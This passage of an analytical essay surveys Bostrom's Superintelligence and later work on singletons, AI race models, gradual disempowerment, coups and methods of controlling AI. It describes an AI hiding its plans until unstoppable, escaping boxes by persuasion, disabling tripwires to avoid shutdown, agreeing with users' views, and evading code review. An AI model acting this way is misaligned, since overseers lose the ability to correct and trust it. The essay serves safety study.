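The definition does not specify what kind of agency a singleton must be. A democratic world republic would qualify, as would a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could oppose. Even a moral code could qualify if it required its followers to favour one another, which would give everyone else a reason to adopt it. A singleton also need not interfere much. A machine might enforce a few background rules, such as a guarantee of security, so quietly that people hardly noticed it. However, a world government would not count if independent space colonies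 lay within reach of Earth.

All these arrangements could solve global coordination problems such as arms races, in which each party does what is best for itself and everyone ends up worse off. But when an ordinary state adopts ruinous policies, its people can leave, and other states can overtake it or offer a better example. A bad singleton would face no such checks because there would be no independent states outside it, and good enough surveillance might make it permanent.

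Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form. He pointed to the long trend from bands of hunter-gatherers through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies. This trend is fairly weak evidence, because the world has never gone from several powers to one, and the United Nations has grown from 51 members in 1945 to 193 now. The argument in *Superintelligence* depends much more on technology.

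### The leader's head start

Bostrom first compares the length of the takeoff with the usual gap between a leader and its nearest follower, using six technology races of the twentieth century. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb 49 months after the United States, and the United States put a person in space about one month after the Soviet Union. The longest gap, 60 months, was for missiles that carry several warheads aimed at different targets. Such gaps are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. He concludes that two projects are very unlikely to go through a fast takeoff at the same time, that several would probably go through a slow one together, and that a moderate takeoff could go either way.

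Even if two takeoffs overlap, one project may win. Bostrom imagines a takeoff that lasts a year. The system takes nine months to reach the crossover, where it starts to do most of the work of improving itself, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A rival six months behind would still be three months short of the crossover when the leader finished.

If all projects follow the same path of exponential growth, with capability doubling every D months, a leader that is L months ahead is 2^(L/D) times as capable as the follower.

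| Capability doubles every | Leader's advantage with a one-month lead | Leader's advantage with a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 1.06 | 1.4 |
| Month | 2 | 64 |
| Week | 20 | 67 million |

If AI capability doubles every year, a six-month lead is a modest commercial advantage, but if it doubles every week, the same lead is 26 doublings and the follower's system is negligible by comparison.

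In a guest contribution to *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014), part of an online reading group on the book, Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. That is a little over 13 doublings, so the team would need a lead of about 13 years, months or weeks at the three rates in the table. A project with 100 billion dollars would need only a hundredfold gain, or fewer than seven doublings. Christiano thought a jump of 10,000 times conceivable but unlikely.

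The leader stays ahead by a constant factor only if growth is exponential. On the earlier curve where recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, a leader with a six-month lead is twice as capable as its follower when the follower starts. It is six times as capable when the leader reaches 10 and 51 times as capable when the leader reaches 100. Where recalcitrance rises with intelligence, the same six-month lead matters much less, because the follower is already at 9.5 when the leader reaches 10.

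#### What the example leaves out

The calculation assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader. One participant in the reading group asked why a rival with access to the leader's code could not just run it. Bostrom thinks a rival committed to a different approach might need many months to switch, even if it could watch the leader closely. Another participant added that the code might depend on particular hardware. Either obstacle could delay the rival, but with monthly doubling, a one-month delay would give the leader only a twofold advantage.

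Ideas also spread without theft. Christiano argued that new technologies usually spread because a small group can earn more by selling or leasing an invention than by using it alone. Grace gave the example that a lone inventor of writing would probably have done badly by keeping it secret in the hope of seizing power. She also pointed out that an AI system could do more valuable work than all of humanity without having any strategic advantage, because thousands of different customers might control its copies.

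Bostrom accepts that imitation helps followers but doubts that it helps them more the further they fall behind. He compares followers to racing cyclists, who are sheltered from the wind just behind the leader but lose that shelter if they drop too far back. A project that is years behind may not understand what the leader is doing well enough to copy it. The leader could also keep its secrets better if AI systems did the work, because it would have no disgruntled employees for competitors to hire.

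Physical limits help the follower. If every project eventually reaches the same ceiling, a follower six months behind catches up six months after the leader gets there, so the leader has to use its advantage before then. Governments may also intervene. Bostrom expects a state to nationalise any project on its territory that it believes is close to a takeoff, and says a powerful state might steal or destroy a project abroad. Christiano thought a government was much more likely to confiscate a dominant company's assets than the company was to start seizing other people's.

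How much this weakens Bostrom's case depends on the doubling time. Theft, trade and politics could easily undo a six-month lead if doubling takes years, but almost nothing that governments or companies do is quick enough to matter if it takes weeks. Forecasts of a moderate takeoff fall between these cases, and Bostrom did not claim to know whether such a takeoff would produce one winner.

### Whether the leader would take over

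A country or project with the power to dominate the world might choose not to use it. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it could have threatened to destroy any other country's program to build them. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann both advocated launching or threatening a first strike. In 1946 the American government instead proposed the Baruch Plan, under which it would give up its monopoly and an international agency would control nuclear technology. Stalin rejected the plan because opponents could outvote the Soviet Union at the United Nations.

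Bostrom lists reasons why people in such a position hold back. They seldom stake everything on a chance of doubling what they have. Many refuse to do certain things whatever the benefit, and they know that revolutions often turn out differently from what their leaders promised. Conspirators also have to fear one another. If 60 people in a group of 100 can take power and exclude the other 40, then 35 of the 60 can later exclude the remaining 25, so each member has reason to leave the existing rules alone. World conquest is also extremely costly.

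He argues that none of this would necessarily restrain a superintelligent machine. It might value each additional galaxy as much as the last, it would be less uncertain about the result, and as a single agent it would have no fellow conspirators. Better technology would also lower the cost. This argument shows only that a machine could lack the usual restraints, and whether it did would depend on the goals its builders gave it. The point about conspirators also assumes that all copies of a system act as one, which is uncertain when a company runs many copies for different users.

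In Bostrom's takeover scenario, a machine that is good at improving itself acquires other abilities, including strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons research. It hides its plans while it gathers resources, and acts openly only when nobody can stop it. Bostrom warns readers not to take the details seriously, since a superintelligence would probably find a better plan than any he could imagine.

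Members of the reading group cited the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires as a precedent, since a few hundred men with better technology defeated states of millions. Others objected that the Spanish had many local allies and that European diseases did much of the damage. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, replied that an AI could have allies too, and that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them. This makes domination by one system easier to imagine, because the system would not need to be stronger than everyone else combined, but it also makes the result depend more on human politics than the worked example suggests.

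### A world with many AIs

Bostrom also devotes a chapter to what he calls multipolar outcomes, in which several superintelligent powers compete after the takeoff, and he does not find them reassuring. If anyone could copy a digital worker cheaply, wages would fall to the cost of running the copy, which might be too little for a person to live on. He compares human workers to horses, whose numbers in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 2 million by the early 1950s because cars and tractors had taken over their work.

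Unlike horses, people own property and can vote. Bostrom estimates that about 30 per cent of the world's income has long gone to capital and the rest to labour. If machines did all the work, nearly all income would go to capital, and in a much larger economy even a small pension fund might make its members rich. People who owned nothing would depend on charity or the state. Machines might also invest better than people, and the human share of the economy would then shrink towards zero, though human wealth could still grow in absolute terms. In the worst case, the machines would not be conscious, and nobody would be there to enjoy the world's enormous wealth.

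Bostrom also does not expect competition to last. If two powers came out of the takeoff a few days apart, with machines that do research thousands of times faster than people, even that lead could be decisive, because one further breakthrough might take hours. Carl Shulman, a researcher who worked with Bostrom, suggested that groups of identical digital minds might form "superorganisms", whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group. Such groups could avoid internal conflict even when they were far larger than a human company or state. The competing powers might also unite by treaty.

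Bostrom concedes that a lead of a few days may not matter if spying and copying speed up as much as research does. The larger problem is that the prediction has no deadline. If competing powers might merge at any later time, no period of competition, however long, counts against the view that there will eventually be one winner.

### Racing to be first

If the winner gets everything, each project has a reason to hurry. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of such a race. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winning team's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

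Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. This means a team does not care who wins when e = 0, and a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster when e = 1.

The model assumes a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning in a rival's place is worth s × e to it, so its expected gain is εse/µ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case lowering its safety makes a disaster more likely by ε, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = µ/(en), provided this is below 1.

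The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from the report's formulas with µ = 1. At this value, the largest possible difference in capability matters as much as giving up all precautions.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
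| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More enmity between teams always makes a disaster more likely, and adding teams usually does too. Surprisingly, the danger also increases when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Adding teams can reduce the risk in one case, when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. A weak team that took risks is then unlikely to beat many rivals.

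The model assumes that the first AI determines the outcome, so its results show how believing in a single winner could affect people, not whether there would be one. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology and merging teams. Merging makes a disaster less likely in most cases, but it leaves more power with whoever controls the merged project, a drawback the model does not include.

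### Global governance as a remedy

Bostrom later argued, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), that the world might need something like a singleton for its own protection. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons were grey rather than black because they need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asked what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not have kept the method secret for long or eliminated the materials.

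The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing serious crimes;
- no institution can reliably solve global problems when states' vital interests conflict;
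- people and states have many different motives, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom uses "devastation" to mean an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

The remedy depends on who would do the damage. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred from mass destruction, which in a world of eight billion would be over 8,000 people. To stop them, he considers "preventive policing", in which the state watches everyone closely enough to intervene before an attack. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software alerts officers to suspicious behaviour. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world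 output. If the danger came from states, for example because a new weapon gave a great advantage to whoever struck first, policing would not help, and a global authority able to make every state comply would be needed. AI is only one of the possible black balls he mentions, along with biological weapons and swarms of killer drones.

An authority of this kind would come close to a singleton and would share the drawback of those in the 2005 paper. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured it, nobody outside could correct the mistake. Bostrom acknowledges this and doesn't say whether the benefits would outweigh the dangers. He also leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The argument supports stronger global governance, but how strongly depends on a probability that nobody knows. A permanent tyranny could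 also be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, so the remedy might cause the kind of loss it was meant to prevent.

### Services instead of a single agent

The most detailed alternative to the single dominant AI came from Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology who was then a researcher at FHI. In his book-length report *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objects that studies of superintelligence usually imagine it as the mind of a rational agent pursuing a goal. The AI systems that developers actually make are products of research and development and perform tasks for people, so he describes AI as a collection of services.

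He set out the reasoning in a talk the same year, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*. AI systems come from research and development, which is a set of tasks. AI can automate tasks, so it can automate more and more of the work of making AI. The result is recursive improvement, as in Bostrom's account, but across many separate tools rather than inside one system that rewrites itself. This eventually leads to "comprehensive AI services", which can do any task that people want automated, including developing new services. Together, the services are generally intelligent, even if no single service is.

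One of Drexler's examples is a translation system that might outperform every human translator and know a great deal about the world while doing nothing except translate. Its goal is bounded, so it has little reason to seek money or power. In Drexler's view, instrumental convergence applies to agents with broad, open-ended goals, and people can get everything they want from AI without building such agents. He also argues that collusion between separate systems would be fragile and easy to disrupt.

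Drexler argues that any dangerous self-improving agent would appear in a world that already had superintelligent services for research, security and planning. People could use these services against the agent, so it would not have the great lead it would need for a decisive strategic advantage. Drexler does not think such a world would be safe, because services could also help criminals and tyrants, produce addictive products, or make it easier for someone to build a dangerous agent.

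In the book, Bostrom had answered a similar proposal to build AI as a tool rather than an agent. He argued that a tool versatile enough to replace an agent might need powerful internal search and planning, which could produce unintended agent-like behaviour. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), written after several conversations with Drexler, calls the ideas important but is sceptical of many of the conclusions. If customers prefer a system that takes a broad goal and works out the rest by itself, companies will sell agents whether or not anyone needs them.

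In *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler judged that his abstract model still fitted reality quite well, though language models had developed very differently from anything he had anticipated. Later events support his account of how AI reaches its users better than his expectation that bounded systems would be enough. Companies now sell AI agents that use tools and carry out long tasks, which counts against his claim that general agents offer no compelling value. But these agents are mostly products that work on tasks their customers choose, and several competing companies provide them.

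In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might first appear in a group of AI agents, none of which has it alone. They call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis. One agent might be good at finding information, another at writing software and a third at checking results, and together they could do what no single one could.

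If a group of agents is more capable than any of its members, testing each agent separately would miss the most capable system. Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents trade inside controlled virtual markets, wholly or partly sealed off from the outside economy, with auditable records, reputations to protect and human oversight. These agents are individually limited, whereas every competitor in Bostrom's multipolar world is already superintelligent. The proposal is weakest when the agents are copies of one model with the same goals, the case in which Bostrom's superorganisms would be strongest, because a market between such copies may provide little competition.

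### Losing control without a takeover

People could lose control of the world even if no AI or project took it from them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests largely because they need people. Consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending in the American economy, and workers have received about 60 per cent of its income for more than a century. Most people have money to spend because someone needs their work.

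If AI does the work more cheaply, this link breaks. Companies that insist on human decisions lose to those that do not, and businesses stop training people for jobs they expect machines to take. A government funded by taxes on AI companies rather than on wages has less reason to listen to its citizens. Each change makes the others harder to resist. For example, voters might want the state to protect their jobs, but companies that gain from automation can spend some of their profits to influence the state and public opinion.

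Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable and perhaps become richer, but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer afford basic needs because machines outbid them for land and energy. Neither outcome requires a sudden jump in capability or an AI that seeks power. Making each AI do what its owner intends would not be enough to prevent them, because every owner would still face the same competition. The researchers say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

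Bostrom had described much of the economic part of the argument in his chapter on multipolar outcomes, including machines' growing share of wealth, but he placed these changes after a takeoff, in a world of superintelligent machines. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could begin with ordinary commercial AI, and they extend the argument to politics and culture.

Their argument depends on people failing to use power while they still have it. Bostrom pointed out that a government could tax the owners of machines and support everyone else at little proportional cost, because the economy would be so much larger. Some states live on oil revenue instead of wages, and they range from generous democracies to dictatorships, so losing the need for workers does not by itself determine how a government treats its people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises another assumption,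 that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. Mass unemployment could lead to unrest, war or strict regulation, any of which might slow or stop AI development.

A singleton might even help here, because much of the pressure comes from competition, which an authority above the competitors could limit. *Superintelligence* treats one dominant power as the main danger, whereas in this account the danger is that nobody has enough power to stop the process.

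### Human winners

The idea of a single winner has survived best in arguments about people who use AI to gain power. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, that whoever had superintelligence would have "complete dominance" over those who did not. His example was the 1991 Gulf War, in which a 20- to 30-year lead in military technology proved decisive against Iraq, which had the world's fourth-largest army. He argued that billions of automated scientists could quickly produce a lead of that size.

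People who accept this often conclude that the United States must build such a system before China does. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* points out that this conclusion rests on several hidden premises, the first being that AI could give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage. The Gulf War gives that premise only limited support because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. A country with them could threaten terrible retaliation even if it were decades behind in everything else.

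In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang take Bostrom's idea of a decisive strategic advantage seriously, but they expect states to fight to prevent it. They think a state that saw a rival close to a monopoly on superintelligence would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and if necessary by bombing data centres. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. If the threat works, a lead of six months never turns into domination. But rivals have to notice the danger in time, and a short or secret takeoff would give them little chance to do so.

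A group could also dominate one country without dominating the world. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought examined this in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed others to carry out their orders, and soldiers and officials can refuse. AI could replace many of those people. *AI-Enabled Coups* warns about AI systems built to be loyal to a single leader, hidden loyalties inserted during development, and a few people having exclusive access to the most capable systems. It recommends that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, that auditors look for hidden loyalties, and that several institutions share access to powerful systems.

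Their argument resembles Bostrom's point about conspirators, since in both cases AI removes the need for accomplices, whether a machine or a president is seizing power. But their argument requires much less than his, because the AI need not have goals of its own and the group need only overpower its own government. This makes the danger more credible than world domination by an AI, though seizing one country could also be a step towards world domination.

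## Limiting what an AI can do and shaping what it wants

Bostrom sees two problems of trust in a project that builds superintelligence. The sponsors need their engineers to serve the project and not themselves. This is the ordinary problem of one person working for another, and audits and background checks help with it. The engineers also need the machine to do what they intend, which Bostrom calls the control problem. Supervision helps less here because of the treacherous turn, and after a fast takeoff no one might be strong enough to correct a mistake. He therefore looks for methods that engineers could put in place before the machine becomes superintelligent.

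Bostrom sorts methods for controlling an AI into two groups. Capability control limits what an AI can do, and motivation selection shapes what it wants to do. As Danaher explains in *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014), capability control should keep the AI from being a threat whatever its motives are. Motivation selection should make it safe even when its capabilities are not restricted.

Suppose an operator tells a superintelligent AI to cure a disease, and the AI's goal is to reduce the number of people with that disease to zero. A drug might achieve this, but so would killing every patient, which could be quicker. Bostrom uses the term "perverse instantiation" for cases like this, where a system meets its stated goal in a way its makers never intended. Brundage quotes an example from Armstrong, in which an AI told to keep people "safe and happy" entombs them in concrete coffins on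 heroin drips. The AI may fully understand what the operator meant and still pursue the goal its engineers gave it.

### Limiting what the AI can do

Boxing means shutting the AI in. Engineers might keep it on a computer with no network connection, inside a metal mesh that blocks radio signals, and let it communicate only through a text screen. The person reading the screen is the weak point, because a superintelligence might persuade or trick them into releasing it. In role-playing experiments, Yudkowsky played the AI and sometimes talked the person guarding it into letting him out.

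Incentive methods give the AI a reason to cooperate. People obey the law partly because others would punish them, and an AI among equally powerful agents might cooperate for the same reason, but no one could punish a system with a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom also considered an AI that wants digital tokens, which its operators would give it for good work. The AI might seize the tokens or doubt that the operators would deliver them, and the operators would need to be able to tell good work from bad. An odder version relies on the AI suspecting that it is in a simulation whose makers reward obedience.

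Stunting limits an AI's intelligence or knowledge. Engineers might run it on slow hardware or withhold data about people and the outside world. Too much stunting makes the AI useless, but with too little it may find a way to improve itself. Bostrom also warned that a superintelligence could infer a great deal from very little data, so nobody could be sure it was ignorant of a given subject.

A tripwire tests the AI for signs of danger, possibly without its knowledge, and shuts it down if it finds any. Bostrom's examples include a fake internet connection that shuts the AI down if it tries to connect, and a regular test that would catch a sudden rise in ability. He valued tripwires mainly during development. A mature superintelligence might notice and disable them, and it would usually have a reason to avoid being shut down, a problem that FHI later studied with DeepMind. A warning also does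 little good if the engineers make a superficial fix and restart the AI.

### Shaping what the AI wants

Direct specification means writing the rules or the goal into the machine. The best-known example of such rules is Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being or let one come to harm. Bostrom thought such words far too vague to turn into code. Almost any action exposes somebody to some risk, and human laws work only because judges interpret them. If engineers instead give the machine a single goal, such as maximising pleasure, they have to define pleasure exactly, and a superintelligence could turn a small error in the definition into a catastrophe.

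Domesticity means giving an AI modest goals, so that it seeks to affect only a small part of the world. This looks easier than teaching it everything that people value. But every action has countless side effects, and nobody knew how to define which ones an AI should count when trying to keep its impact small. The AI might also take extreme measures to make sure it had stayed within its limits.

With indirect normativity, engineers describe a process for finding the right values and leave the AI to carry it out. Bostrom's main example is Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly the wishes humanity would share if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be. He found the approach promising because a superintelligence should be better than its makers at working out the right values, and because today's moral errors would not become permanent.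 Engineers would still have to decide whose wishes count and how to extrapolate them, and the wishes might conflict. They would also have to make the AI want to follow the answer, which is part of the original problem.

Augmentation takes a mind that already has acceptable motives and makes it more intelligent. The mind could be a person with biological enhancements or a detailed software copy of a human brain. The method doesn't help a project that builds an AI from scratch. Enhancement could also damage the motives that made the mind a good choice, and people with great power have sometimes behaved badly.

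### One request, eight methods

The table follows the request to cure a disease through all eight methods.

| Method | What it changes | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Boxing | The AI can only send scientists a written recipe for a drug | The drug has a hidden effect that the scientists miss |
| Incentives | Operators pay the AI in tokens when patients recover | The AI fakes the recoveries or takes the tokens |
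| Stunting | The AI runs slowly and sees only data about this disease | It is too weak to find a cure, or infers more than anyone expected |
| Tripwires | A monitor stops the AI if it tries to gain access to other computers | The AI finds a route that nobody is monitoring |
| Direct specification | The goal includes a rule against harming patients | Every drug has side effects, so "harm" needs an exact definition |
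| Domesticity | The AI wants to find one treatment and otherwise change very little | A successful cure changes millions of lives |
| Indirect normativity | The AI works out what people would want on reflection, and acts on that | It gets their wishes wrong, or finds that they conflict |
| Augmentation | An enhanced human mind, which knows why people want a cure, does the research | The enhancement changes what that mind cares about |

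Under the first four methods, killing the patients would still satisfy the AI's goal. Engineers only make the killing harder or give the AI a stronger incentive to do something else. The other four methods change which solutions the AI looks for, so if they worked, they would also protect against dangers that nobody had thought to guard against.

### Why Bostrom put motives first

Bostrom thought that capability control could help only temporarily, and that people would have to learn how to give a superintelligence good motives unless they meant to keep it locked up forever. An AI is useful because it affects the world, so each restriction that makes it safer also makes it less useful. For example, a boxed AI can suggest a drug for a disease, but people have to test and make the drug, and they can check the AI's reasoning only as far as they understand it.

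Containment is also less likely to hold the longer it must last. If a box has a constant chance p of failing on any day, the chance that it holds for n days is (1 − p)^n. With p at one in a thousand, it has a 69 per cent chance of lasting a year and less than a 3 per cent chance of lasting ten. Reducing p to one in 100,000 raises the ten-year figure to 96 per cent. But if ten independent projects each had a box that good, the chance that all ten would hold for ten years would again be only 69 per cent. These figures are optimistic because they assume that the AI never gets better at escaping.

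In *Superintelligence 13*, another post for the reading group, Grace compared capability control with slowing down AI research. Both help while people look for a better solution, but someone less careful can build an unrestrained AI in the meantime. She added that this might be too pessimistic. A contained system could perhaps help its makers solve the harder problem of motives, which would make the extra time very valuable, but they would have to rely on advice from an AI they did not yet trust.

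The ranking therefore depends on how capable the AI is. If a system can outwit any guard, a box adds little protection, and safety depends almost entirely on the system's motives. If it is clever but still makes obvious mistakes, a good box may be more reliable than shaping its motives, because engineers can inspect a network connection more easily than a motive. Bostrom was writing about the first kind of system, but developers have so far had to contain only the second.

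### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

The choice of method also depends on what sort of system engineers build. Bostrom distinguishes four types:

- An oracle answers questions. Asked about the disease, it describes a treatment.
- A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. It would develop the treatment, deliver it to patients and stop.
- A sovereign has a broad, open-ended mandate, such as improving human health, and decides for itself which diseases to tackle and how.
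- A tool is software without goals of its own. A chemist might use one to search for promising molecules.

An oracle is the easiest kind of AI to box, because it needs only a channel for its answers. Engineers could also build several oracles and compare their answers. But an oracle can use its answers to manipulate people, and whoever controls it can ask how to defeat their enemies. Brundage observes that Bostrom found most of the intuitively appealing approaches, including oracles, to be surprisingly dangerous.

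Boxing a genie makes little sense when its purpose is to act in the world. The genie could instead show its operator a preview of the likely results and ask for confirmation. This would catch the plan to kill the patients if the preview was honest and the operator understood it. Bostrom thought the difference between a genie and a sovereign was smaller than it looks. A genie safe enough to use must understand what people mean and care about it, and such a machine might be nearly safe enough to act without orders, as a sovereign does. One advantage of a sovereign is that nobody can later command it to serve their private ambitions, but its makers have to get its goals right from the start.

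Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had urged people worried about AI to favor tools. Bostrom had doubts about tools with powerful internal search, even when nothing in the software resembles an agent. He described an experiment in which researchers used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. The resulting circuit provided a signal, but it did so by acting as a radio receiver and picking one up from nearby computers. A search for a way to reduce cases of a disease could go wrong in the same way if someone carried out the result without understanding it.

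### Training in place of specification

*Superintelligence* mostly describes engineers who choose a goal and then try to put it into a machine. Developers of language models instead train a model to predict huge amounts of text, then train it further to behave as they want. The model's tendencies come from this training, and nobody can point to a line of code that contains its goal.

One common method is learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and engineers use these comparisons to fit a second model, the reward model, that gives each answer a score. If two answers score a and b, engineers usually model the chance that a person prefers the first as 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)). A one-point lead means a 73 per cent chance, and a three-point lead means 95 per cent. The engineers then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers.

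Bostrom had also considered learning, in a chapter of the book that surveys ways to load values into a machine. One of these is reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it. He thought this unsuitable for a superintelligence, which might take control of the reward signal instead of earning the reward. He was more hopeful about an AI that treats human values as unknown and estimates them from evidence. Training on human feedback combines elements of both, since developers estimate what people prefer and then reward the model for providing it. But Bostrom's learner has a fixed final goal, which is to act on whatever the right values turn out to be. Feedback training makes some kinds of behaviour more likely without giving a language model such a goal.

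Written constitutions, which describe in ordinary language how a model should behave, are just as hard to classify. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Research and releases* describes the Model Spec as an account of intended behaviour organised around core values and human oversight. Developers can use such a text in training by having a model judge which of two answers fits the principles better. The approach resembles direct specification because people write the principles down, but it is also a little like indirect normativity because those people rely on the model to work out what they meant in cases they never discussed. A rule that the model should check with the user before doing anything irreversible is close to domesticity.

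Training has made it easier to convey human concepts to a machine than *Superintelligence* led readers to expect. Bostrom feared that engineers would have to define ideas such as happiness in a programming language. Language models instead learn roughly what people mean by such words from text, before anyone trains them to be helpful. A model asked to cure a disease will hardly need to be told that a dead patient doesn't count as cured. This makes it much easier to explain a goal to a machine, but it doesn't guarantee that the machine will pursue that goal, because the AI in Bostrom's examples also knew what people meant.

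Training has brought a difficulty that the book's picture of specified goals tends to obscure. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a plan by Google DeepMind researchers, gives two sources of misaligned behaviour. One is specification gaming, in which the training signal rewards something the designers did not want. In a small-scale case of perverse instantiation, one model commenting on arguments agreed with the user's stated opinion 80 per cent of the time, perhaps because human raters had preferred answers that matched their own views.

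Goal misgeneralisation is the other source, and it can occur even when the training signal rewards the right behaviour. The system learns a different goal that happens to fit everything it saw in training, and the difference shows only in new situations. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI that writes software and earns a reward whenever the company puts its code into use. While reviewers check everything carefully, writing good code and getting code accepted mostly require the same behaviour. Once the AI has more permissions and less supervision, it can get bad code accepted by avoiding the review. (Their example involves some specification gaming too, as the reward ignores subtle faults.)

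The engineers Bostrom describes know which goal they wrote and worry about its consequences, but engineers who train a model may not know which goal it has learned, or whether it has anything as definite as a goal. Shah and colleagues had seen examples of goal misgeneralisation, but none that produced a long-term goal. They were more uncertain about whether that would happen than about any other step towards an AI that deliberately deceives its makers. Developers who train models therefore need a way to find out which motives a model has learned, as well as a way to select them.

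### The split in company safeguards

Since developers cannot yet read a model's motives reliably, they combine both of Bostrom's approaches. Shah and colleagues set out two lines of defence against a misaligned AI. Model-level measures are meant to produce a model that pursues the intended goal. For example, two copies of a model might point out flaws in each other's answers, so that a human judge can reward the better answer even on a subject the judge could not assess alone. System-level measures are meant to prevent serious harm if that training has failed. They treat the model like an untrusted employee, limiting its access to files and networks and using other software to monitor what it does. The field of AI control now studies how to get useful work from possibly misaligned models by restricting and monitoring them.

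The DeepMind plan distinguishes changing the model from changing its surroundings, whereas Bostrom distinguishes limiting an AI's abilities from shaping its motives. To guard against people who misuse AI, for example, Shah and colleagues consider removing dangerous knowledge from the model, though they report that nobody has managed to do this well. This would be a model-level measure in DeepMind's scheme, and Bostrom would call it stunting the AI, a way of limiting its abilities.

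The plan is also less ambitious than the book. It covers systems about as capable as the top 1 per cent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leaves the novel risks of superintelligence for later work. It assumes that capability will not make large jumps, so that developers can test each method before they need a stronger one. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the plan could fail if such a jump occurs.

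OpenAI changes the balance between the two approaches as a model moves towards release. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes four kinds of safeguard: aligning the model, isolating it, blocking dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring its behaviour. A model must pass a safety review, covering both the model and its safeguards, before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release.

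During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, describes these measures. OpenAI trains its most advanced models without an internet connection, behind three layers of separation, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. If monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet, the system alerts security staff and automatically stops the job. A central control system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's own program has no way to stop.

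OpenAI's initial controls on a model resemble Bostrom's box with a tripwire. Once employees start using the model for their work, it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI therefore tests the model's alignment before this step and relies more heavily on that alignment afterwards, along with classifiers that block dangerous requests and further monitoring. The tests also cover how easy the model is to monitor, because a model that writes out its intention to cheat while reasoning is easier to catch than one that does not.

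This order agrees with Bostrom's view that containment can only be temporary. A useful model has to be released from containment eventually, and its motives matter more once it is. The big difference is that OpenAI repeats the process with every new model and can learn from failures, while Bostrom feared a system that would allow no second attempt. OpenAI also does not claim to have proved its methods adequate. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published two months earlier, called a full safety case (a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe) an aspiration that the company was still working towards.

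#### Safe because not yet capable

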